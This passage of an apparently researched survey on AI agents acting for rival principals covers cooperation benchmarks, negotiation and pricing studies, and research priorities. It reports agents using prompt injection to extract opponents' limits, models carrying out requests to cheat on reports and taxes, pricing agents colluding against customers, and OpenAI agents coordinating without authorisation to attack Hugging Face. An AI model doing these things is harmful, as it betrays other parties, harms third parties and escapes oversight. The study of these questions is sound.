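The models played four games. The first two were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5. In the third, a public goods game, each of three players either kept 1 point or put it into a pot that grew by half and was split equally. In the fourth, a trust game, one player decided whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Each got 10 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If the investor invested and the other player kept everything, the investor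 got nothing and the other player got 20.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. One version of reputation showed agents only their new partners' recent records, and another also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.

Each agent first proposed a rule for the mediator or the terms of a contract. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent decided whether to hand its move to the winning mediator, or whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed. Tewolde and colleagues let only one proposal win because agents choosing among several similar ones might have failed to pick the same one.

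The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that the agents get 0 if they all defect and 1 if they all cooperate.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
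| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Contracts beat mediation overall almost entirely because of the public goods game, and repetition did best in the trust game.

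Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and extra information made it even less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, even though a selfish agent has less reason to protect its reputation when the game is likely to end sooner.

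### Who gains

Without a mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected, which was the loyal choice given their instructions. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, and its average payoff was lower than if everyone had defected. The next table shows each model's results on the same scale.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
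| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Mediation raised the group's average more than repetition did, but a principal represented by GPT-4o would have got twice as much from repetition as from mediation. This was mainly because GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, a control failure caused by poor capability. In some replies it identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

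Some of what the weak agents lost went to the strong ones. Claude averaged 2.08 points in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, more than the 2 points each side gets from mutual cooperation. A mediator can't transfer points, so Claude's side must sometimes have received 3 while the other side got nothing. Both Gemini models scored above 1 with contracts, so they took more than an equal share of the gains from full cooperation.

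Still, the two mechanisms that agents designed raised a model's average payoff in 47 of 48 comparisons with no mechanism (six models in four games, under each mechanism). The exception was Claude in the public goods game with contracts, where it averaged 0.85 points, compared with 1.04 without a mechanism. The margin of error was 0.62 points either way, so this may be chance. But Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts, and Qwen averaged 1.78 in the same game, more than the 1.5 each player gets if all contribute.

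A weak agent didn't have to design a good rule itself, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate, but the rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

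Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. Tewolde and colleagues separately tested the mechanisms on a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too. Contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve this easier problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### When principals switch to better agents

Principals would probably replace an agent that kept doing badly. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those with higher payoffs. If model $i$ has share $x_i$ and payoff $f_i$, its share at the next step is

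$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

This selection is strong. Over the experiment's 1,000 steps, a model that always earned 0.1 less than another would shrink relative to it by a factor of about 22,000.

Without a mechanism, selection reduced the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02 by removing the more cooperative agents. With repetition, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it rose to almost exactly 1. A model that did well by exploiting others could lose its advantage as selection removed them. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

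This result reverses the usual effect of competition between agents. In the earlier examples, owners who chose managers in their own interest ended up in a prisoner's dilemma, and people who copied the highest earner in Huynh and colleagues' single groups ended up with the lowest contributor. Here, self-interested choice favours agents that cooperate under the mechanism. But the simulation describes a large population in which each principal cares about its own payoff, so it is weak evidence about two or three rivals, who might keep an agent because it hurts the others more than it hurts them.

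### How far control survived

CoopEval provides good evidence that agents can cooperate more while staying loyal to their own side. Each agent was told throughout to maximise its own points, and when another model classified the agents' written reasoning, self-interest was the most common justification.

The odd results under reputation suggest that the models didn't always follow their incentives. They may have treated the presence of a mechanism as a cue to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stricter test would offer them a contract that pays only 0.5 points for cooperating. An agent would still gain half a point by defecting, so one that only maximized its points should defect even after signing.

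The principal was again represented only by a score. Nobody had to approve the contract an agent signed, the agents had no secrets to protect, and enforcement was perfect. The scores also omit effects on anyone outside the game. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the traveller's dilemma, the players are two sellers setting prices, so cooperating would mean forming a cartel. The paper warns that its mechanisms could support such collusion.

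### Contracts on a coloured board

CoopEval's games involve one simple choice at a time. Wyse and colleagues' CT-Bench requires agents to plan a route as well as bargain. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. Each player's objective is its own score, not beating the other.

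In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, each playing a copy of itself, agents failed to pay for 32% of the moves they had promised to cover, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some agents may have run out of the right chips, and others may have broken the promise to save 5 points, which is loyal to their principal in a game played only once.

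The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving. In the most successful version, software recorded which squares each player would pay for and transferred the chips automatically. A player who couldn't pay immediately scored zero. Over all 80 boards, these contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Leaving the contract in ordinary language was worse than having no contract. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic one and 46% with one in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, an average of 2.6 of the 4 that the players needed help with. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra deals they still needed, because they treated the incomplete contract as sufficient. When they turned down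 a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under automatic contracts.

### Why unequal positions caused trouble

On half of the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they had never interacted.

An example shows why this is hard. Suppose each player starts with 16 chips and the shortest route takes six moves. The strong player has the chips for all six of its moves, and the weak player needs help with one. The strong player can finish alone with 10 chips left and a score of 70.

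| Deal | Strong player | Weak player |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| The strong player pays for one of the weak player's moves | 65 | 75 |
| Each pays for one of the other's moves | 70 | 70 |
| The strong player pays for one move and the weak player for two | 75 | 65 |

An equal exchange gives the strong player nothing for its help, even though it looks fair. To gain, its agent has to ask for more than it gives and find a new route that uses its partner's chips to cross squares it would otherwise have avoided. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to plan the contract and the new route together and settled for balanced terms. On these boards, 49% of the automatic contracts covered the same number of squares for each player.

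The results fit this explanation. Automatic contracts raised the weak player's average score by 68%, while the strong player's score didn't change significantly. Cooperation improved, apparently without hurting either player, but the strong player's agent didn't do what it was told to do. It had something valuable to sell and got almost nothing for it. This looks like a lack of skill, since the agents had the right goal and a strong bargaining position.

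The form of the contract also affected the split. In another version, players could promise each other up to 20 of their final points. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was promised any points. Strong players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. A principal in a strong position may therefore do better with a contract about money than with one about who does which task, and its partner may prefer the contract about tasks.

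CT-Bench supports a weaker conclusion about control than CoopEval does. Each model played only a copy of itself, so the results don't show what happens when a principal with a weak negotiator faces a rival with a good one. Most models also played each board only once, and all six are now well behind the strongest systems.

### Teaching a model to treat two threats alike

Surrogate goals aim to make a failed negotiation less harmful, not to make agreement more likely. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether a model could respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a real one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is that the company will spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours if the owner refuses, while the surrogate threat is that it will burn the same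 sum of its own money.

The researchers built 101 such scenarios by having GPT-4 generate them, then filtering and correcting them by hand. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. The prompt told the agent to work solely for its user and to give in only when refusing would be worse. The prompt had to be detailed because some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. In both cases a surrogate goal would have appeared to work without changing anything.

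Let $p_s$ be the probability that the original agent gives in to the real threat in scenario $s$, and $q_s$ the probability that the modified agent gives in to the surrogate threat. The main score is the average of $(q_s - p_s)^2$, so a perfect surrogate goal scores zero. If $q_s$ is too high, the user's agent gives in too often, and if it is too low, the threatener does better by making the real threat.

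The researchers sampled each response only 20 times, so two agents that each gave in half the time would typically appear to differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the difference they expected from chance alone.

The simplest of the four methods compared was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with the responses it had given to real ones.

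The other two used scaffolding, a program that calls the model several times. One call checks whether the message threatens to burn money. If it does, a second call rewrites the message as the corresponding real threat, and a final call responds to the rewritten version. The final call doesn't receive the original message, so its response can't depend on the original threat being harmless. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model used for rewriting.

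| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and real threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire or an art installation. An agent that adopted the surrogate goal too broadly might waste its user's resources trying to prevent the burning. Scaffolding did best here because the original agent handles any message in which the program detects no surrogate threat. Scaffolding also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse, mostly because the model refused more often.

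The researchers favour scaffolding overall, though its lead over fine-tuning is less certain than the table suggests. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With the ordinary scaffolding method, that model often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The comparison between the two best methods is therefore mostly across different models.

The results are encouraging for control. Fine-tuned and scaffolded agents responded to real threats much as before, and scaffolding had little effect on their other behaviour. But the study doesn't show that anyone benefits, because the threatener was only a character in a text. Taken alone, the new behaviour costs the user money, since the agent sometimes pays to prevent something harmless. The user gains only if the threatener switches from threatening to spread rumours to threatening to burn money.

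The study gives two reasons why a threatener might not switch to the harmless threat. First, it may not believe that the agent treats the two threats alike, which would be hard to show with scaffolding if the user could secretly remove the program around the model. Second, if the agent does treat them exactly alike, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To address the second problem, the researchers suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, though this could harm the user if a threatener doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

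Real conflicts also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. A business threatened with negative advertising could prepare a positive campaign, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response. For such cases, the researchers propose measuring how much other agents can extract from the agent by using each kind of threat. This test would require a live opponent, and it would also show whether threateners accept the surrogate.

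## Evidence from people who delegate and from deployed systems

In the language-model experiments so far, a score or an invented client stood in for the principal, so the researchers decided what it wanted. Real people have to choose what to ask of an agent, and they may ask for something they wouldn't do themselves. The model by Sourbut and colleagues leaves this out, because its principals' payoffs are fixed and depend only on the outcome.

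### People who program machines to cooperate

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, which found that delegation can make people more cooperative. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a four-person dilemma. Each time their simulated car stopped, they could run the air conditioning for comfort or turn it off to save energy. Half decided at each of ten stops, and the other half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they rated themselves.

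Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises the other four experiments. Programming made short-term selfish rewards less prominent in people's minds. The effect persisted when people could reprogram the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. People still adjusted their programs to how their counterparts behaved.

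The machine itself may not be the cause of the fairer behavior. In a related study by de Melo, people behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in every situation, without being told that they were programming an agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes this result in its review of earlier work.

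Their own experiment used the shared-pool game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, with a 90% risk of losing everything if the group missed its target. Some participants played directly. Others either chose one of five simple programs to play for them or set up their own, and couldn't change the program once the game began.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
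|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six programs chosen from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six programs set up by participants | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

Altogether, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Payoffs also varied more under delegation, so principals shared the cost of success less evenly.

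*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up with a less favourable result. The 460 participants played in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, the group target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The gap was widest when players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4. In that version, 91% of the direct groups succeeded, but only about half of the delegating groups did.

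Groups that delegated contributed about as much as the direct groups when there were five options, and more when there were only three (0, 2 or 4), so the people who delegated weren't asking for less cooperation. But their totals were scattered widely around the target because nobody could step in to correct a shortfall. At this level of risk, a player can expect 20 coins from either meeting the target exactly or contributing nothing, but only about 10 from contributing a fair share and just missing the target.

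The programs therefore failed because they lacked capability, even though their principals had asked for cooperation. A language-model agent might avoid this problem because it can adjust during the game. Delegation did help people recover from failure. After their group missed the target, people who had delegated increased their contributions in a second game, whereas groups that had played directly tended to contribute less.

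### People who let a machine cheat

Delegation can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people for ten reported die rolls, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. One experiment assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting in one of three ways. Another let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half of those offered a machine used it. The two experiments had almost the same results.

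| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues propose that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Suppose a principal would gain 5 from a lie, but ordering it explicitly would cause guilt equivalent to losing 8. The principal won't write the order, but might turn a dial towards profit if the guilt from doing so is equivalent to losing only 2. The money at stake is the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on the outcome can't explain the difference in behaviour.

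The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time, and some participants may just have picked the middle. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the gap between 95% and 75%, because people had to write out each false report.

These results make it harder to say what control means. If a machine lies for someone who set the dial to profit, it has followed the request, but it has probably departed from how that person would usually act, since most people are honest when they report for themselves. An individual alignment score would depend on whether we took the principal's preferences from the request or from their usual conduct.

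Written instructions produced less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine agent, about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though obeying paid better. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in a task where people could under-report income to reduce a tax that went to the Red Cross. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now dated.

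The machines were better agents by the standard of control, because a human who refuses to cheat disobeys the principal. That refusal protects the Red Cross, which has no agent in the game. Principals may also prefer agents that won't refuse. In a supplementary study, people who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

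Neither task involved a rival, so it remains uncertain whether people would ask a machine to deceive another principal's agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies in which people who designed agents for trading or negotiation made them more selfish rather than more cooperative. One possible explanation is that people who plan ahead pay more attention to the whole payoff, which would favour contributing when the group faces a 90% risk and cheating when nobody checks the die. This explains the air-conditioning result less easily, because each participant gave up some comfort to save energy.

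Delegation doesn't always damage cooperation, even when others can't detect it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other side couldn't tell. An index of payoffs did not differ significantly between people who didn't know whether they faced a human or the model (0.71) and people who knew they faced a human (0.69).

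### Agents that bargain for customers

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer, and in the last two, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

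Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more for themselves and created more value in total. But they got less from each completed deal than colder agents did. In an invented example that follows the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, a deal is worth 100 to the two sides together. A warm agent that closes 80% of its deals and takes 45 from each earns an average of 36 and leaves 44 for the other side. A cold agent that closes 60% and takes 55 earns 33 and leaves 27. The warm agent here serves its own principal better, though looking only at completed deals would suggest the opposite.

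The agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to override the other model's instructions. The commands made opposing agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, so one principal gained because the other lost control of its agent. One agent that used this tactic ranked in the bottom 4% for how its counterparts rated the experience.

A different agent, instructed to analyse both sides' priorities before negotiating and to keep that analysis secret, did well on every measure. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value and the 93rd for the value it claimed. Its principal and the other side both benefited, so cooperation and control can improve together when the terms leave room for joint gains. But the competition rewarded agents for leaving a good impression, and a firm that cared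 only about profit might write different instructions.

In a market, an agent also has to find someone to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing.

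For example, suppose the items cost $15 on average, so a suitable order is worth $30 to the customer. At a price of $12, the customer gains $18 and the restaurant takes in $12. A higher price moves money from the customer to the restaurant but leaves the total at $30. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $12, the restaurant still takes in $12, and the total is zero.

When the customers' agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved nearly the highest possible gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

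The customers' total gain doesn't show how much of that loss went to the businesses. But in the example, paying the average price instead of $12 would reduce the customer's gain by only a sixth. Higher prices alone are unlikely to explain a 65% fall, so in many cases the agents probably placed an unsuitable order or none, which wasted gains that both sides could have shared.

Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, and all of them tended to accept the first proposal they received. This bias gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good offers. The customers' agents had the right goal but pursued it badly, which is a control failure caused by poor capability. The bias could also weaken competition, because a business that wins orders by replying first has little reason to lower its price.

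Since 2022, Walmart has used negotiating agents from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that these agents close deals with human vendors in days instead of weeks or months. Speed alone doesn't show who got the better terms. A supplier might agree quickly because the offer is good or because it can't risk losing the customer.

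### Rivals that delegate their prices

Pricing is the clearest case in which rivals already delegate to machines that may cooperate with each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

In the earlier example of two firms competing on price, each firm charges 21 and earns 242 if both managers maximise profit. If both firms charged 26.50, each would earn 272.25, which is the highest combined profit they can reach. A firm that undercut its rival by charging about 22.40 would earn about 306 for one round, but the rival could then return to 21 for good. Given that response, undercutting doesn't pay if the chance of another round is at least about 53%.

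Pricing algorithms can learn to collude on their own. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that set prices repeatedly by Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action will earn in the long run. The algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response is evidence of collusion, whereas high prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete.

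Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They couldn't see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. In the 2020 version of their paper, stations that adopted the software increased their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

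Language models reach high prices more quickly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own, partly to avoid a price war. Seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. An owner could therefore cause collusion by accident, or cause it deliberately with an instruction that looks harmless.

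In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents set quantities instead of prices for several products and divided the market between them. Each firm then faces less competition in the products it keeps, and a regulator who watched only for matching prices could miss the arrangement.

If only the owners count as principals, these are successes of both control and cooperation, because the agents earn more for their owners and reach a jointly better outcome. In the example with two firms, raising prices from 21 to 26.50 removes all of the owners' welfare regret. But the owners gain about 61 in total while their customers lose about 212. When the customers are included, the same prices cause a large net loss, and better control wouldn't remove it, because no agent has failed its principal.

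Sellers can even advertise an algorithm's ability to raise prices. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm that its seller marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that engaged in unlawful price fixing. When rival landlords use the same software, one system acts for all of them, so it resembles a mediator more than a set of separate agents.

Agents can also cooperate against the wishes of the people who run them. Reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe how OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation during a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. The agents all belonged to one developer, so the incident involved cooperation without control but did not involve rivals delegating against each other.

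### Causes that look the same from outside

Suppose an investigator finds that both firms in the example charge 22 instead of 21. At least three causes would produce this price.

| Cause | Did control work? | Effect of giving each owner a loyal, competent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both owners chose soft managers to influence each other | Yes, by the owners' choice | None, since the owners could already have appointed one |
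| Loyal agents learned to keep prices high together | Yes | None, unless the new agents don't learn to collude |
| Both agents overestimate unit cost by 1.50 | No | Prices fall to 21 |

The investigator could calculate from costs and demand that a firm's most profitable response to a rival charging 22 would be 21.25. But in all three cases the firm departs from that response in the same way. To tell the cases apart, the investigator would need to know what the owners wanted and how each agent would respond to a price cut. Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut in a simulation, but someone studying petrol stations has to wait for one.

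The same difficulty affects bargaining. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the researchers assigned every customer's payoffs, so they know that accepting the first proposal was often a mistake. A real customer in a hurry might want an agent to accept the first proposal. Researchers studying a deployed agent usually see the deal it made, but not the worst terms each side would have accepted or the offers it never received. So they can't calculate how much a better agent would have gained, or whether that gain would have come from the other side.

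Reading an agent's instructions would help a regulator, because an order to keep prices high reveals what the owner wanted. But Fish and colleagues found that innocuous phrases can also raise prices, and reading one of those wouldn't reveal whether the owner knew what it would do.

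## How much research effort multi-principal delegation deserves

Funders have the regulator's problem on a larger scale. They must divide money and researchers between work on control failures and work on cooperation failures without knowing how much harm each will cause. Some researchers want much more work on rivals that delegate to AI agents, while others would first make single agents trustworthy. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects such disagreements to be mainly about quantities, such as how likely different conflicts are and how much research on conflict achieves compared with research on alignment.

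### The case for more effort

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* sets out research directions for each combination of stakeholders and systems, but does not argue for an order of priority. Later in 2020, Critch ranked ten fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored each out of 10 for how much it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad, and called the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows five of the fields.

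| Field | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | One person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No people, several systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Several people, one system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability (understanding how AI reaches decisions) | One person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
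| Accountability in machine learning | Several people, several systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch favours only some kinds of multi-agent research. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expects companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He rates interpretability highly, partly because institutions that can't understand each other's AI will find it harder to cooperate.

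He also considers most alignment research unhelpful for preventing extinction, because it speeds up the deployment of powerful systems and leaves less time for treaties. ARCHES raises a similar worry, according to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The argument depends on how companies decide when to release a system. If a company releases a system once it is 99% reliable, research that gets it there a year sooner only moves the release up a year. If the release date is fixed, the same research makes the system more reliable. The worry also applies to cooperation research, since companies will let agents deal with strangers sooner if the agents do it well.

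Critch favors doing technical work early mainly because it makes regulation more feasible. A company can dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but this is harder if researchers have already published them. A ban on algorithmic collusion, for instance, would be easier to defend if regulators had a reliable test for such collusion.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) says that other surveys of AI risk focus mainly on individual systems. It examines the new problems that arise when advanced agents interact. One of its case studies is the German petrol stations, where testing one station's software alone could have missed the problem. Dafoe and colleagues had proposed cooperative AI as a separate field in 2020.

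The Center on Long-Term Risk also gives a reason to do this research early. DiGiovanni warns that early commitments can rule out safe Pareto improvements. If so, research finished after such a commitment would be too late to prevent it.

### The case for alignment first

Nobody can rely on an agreement if the agents that must carry it out may ignore it, as in the earlier two-year dispute. Contracts and mediators are also unreliable when agents sign terms that their principals never authorised. On this view, cooperation research is useful only if control research succeeds first.

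The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that some conflict research could help even if alignment fails. If developers avoid training environments that reward spite, a misaligned AI might be less eager to fight. They would have to do this before the AI starts behaving well only to satisfy its trainers. The Center suggests that even crude changes to the training data could help, but doesn't claim to have shown this.

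Another argument for waiting is that aligned AI systems could do the cooperation research, probably much faster than people can. Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. If the hypothesis is true, today's research matters mostly for the period before such systems exist.

Critch calls it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. This is a good reason to keep some human experts working on the subject, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

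Waiting also makes sense only for questions that aren't urgent. Under DiGiovanni's agenda, his group is now studying which early decisions could rule out safe agreements, and it plans to leave less urgent questions, such as how an AI's views on decision theory affect its incentives, to future AI assistants. A funder could sort alignment research by urgency too, since some of it could also wait for better assistants.

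Companies also have commercial reasons to build cooperative agents, because few customers will pay for a negotiator that never closes a deal. Critch's own forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would no longer be neglected by 2030 fits this argument. But the incentive applies only to cooperation that benefits paying customers. It is strong for routine supplier contracts and weak for rare conflicts between states, and it can lead sellers to adopt agents that cooperate to keep prices high.

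Commercial pressure also favours alignment, since users want assistants that do what they ask. Critch gives preference learning a low score partly for this reason. An advocate of alignment can answer that ordinary use rewards agents for seeming obedient, and such agents could still behave dangerously in unusual situations. The market will probably make agents both more loyal and better at making deals in everyday use, so the dispute is mostly about rare and severe failures of control and cooperation.

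### An illustration with two factors

The best use of money depends on how the two kinds of failure combine. Suppose, for example, that a good outcome requires both control and cooperation to succeed, and that they succeed independently with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. The chance of a good outcome is then $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$.

| Improvement | New chance of a good outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|
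| Ten points more control | $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ | 0.08 |
| Ten points more cooperation | $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ | 0.05 |

Control research is worth more here because cooperation is more likely to succeed than control, so an extra success at control is less likely to be undone by a failure of cooperation. If the two chances were reversed, cooperation research would be worth more. With these numbers, cooperation research is still the better investment if raising the chance of cooperation by ten percentage points costs less than five eighths as much as raising the chance of control by the same amount.

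The calculation assumes that control and cooperation are independent, meaning that cooperation is just as likely to succeed whether or not control does. It also assumes that research on one leaves the other unchanged. Both assumptions are doubtful. If loyal agents usually solve coordination problems themselves, cooperation might succeed 95% of the time once control has succeeded. Raising the chance of control by ten percentage points would then add 0.095 to the chance that both succeed, while making cooperation certain would add only 0.025. But if making agents more loyal reduced the chance of cooperation from 0.8 to 0.67, the same ten-point increase would add almost nothing.

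The answer changes if the two kinds of losses add together. Suppose a group of principals loses 50 units a year to control failures and another 20 to cooperation failures. Preventing one unit of either loss is worth the same, so a funder should choose whichever reduction is cheaper. If $1 million of research can remove 2 units of control losses or 3 units of cooperation losses, the funder should spend it on cooperation, even though control failures do more damage.

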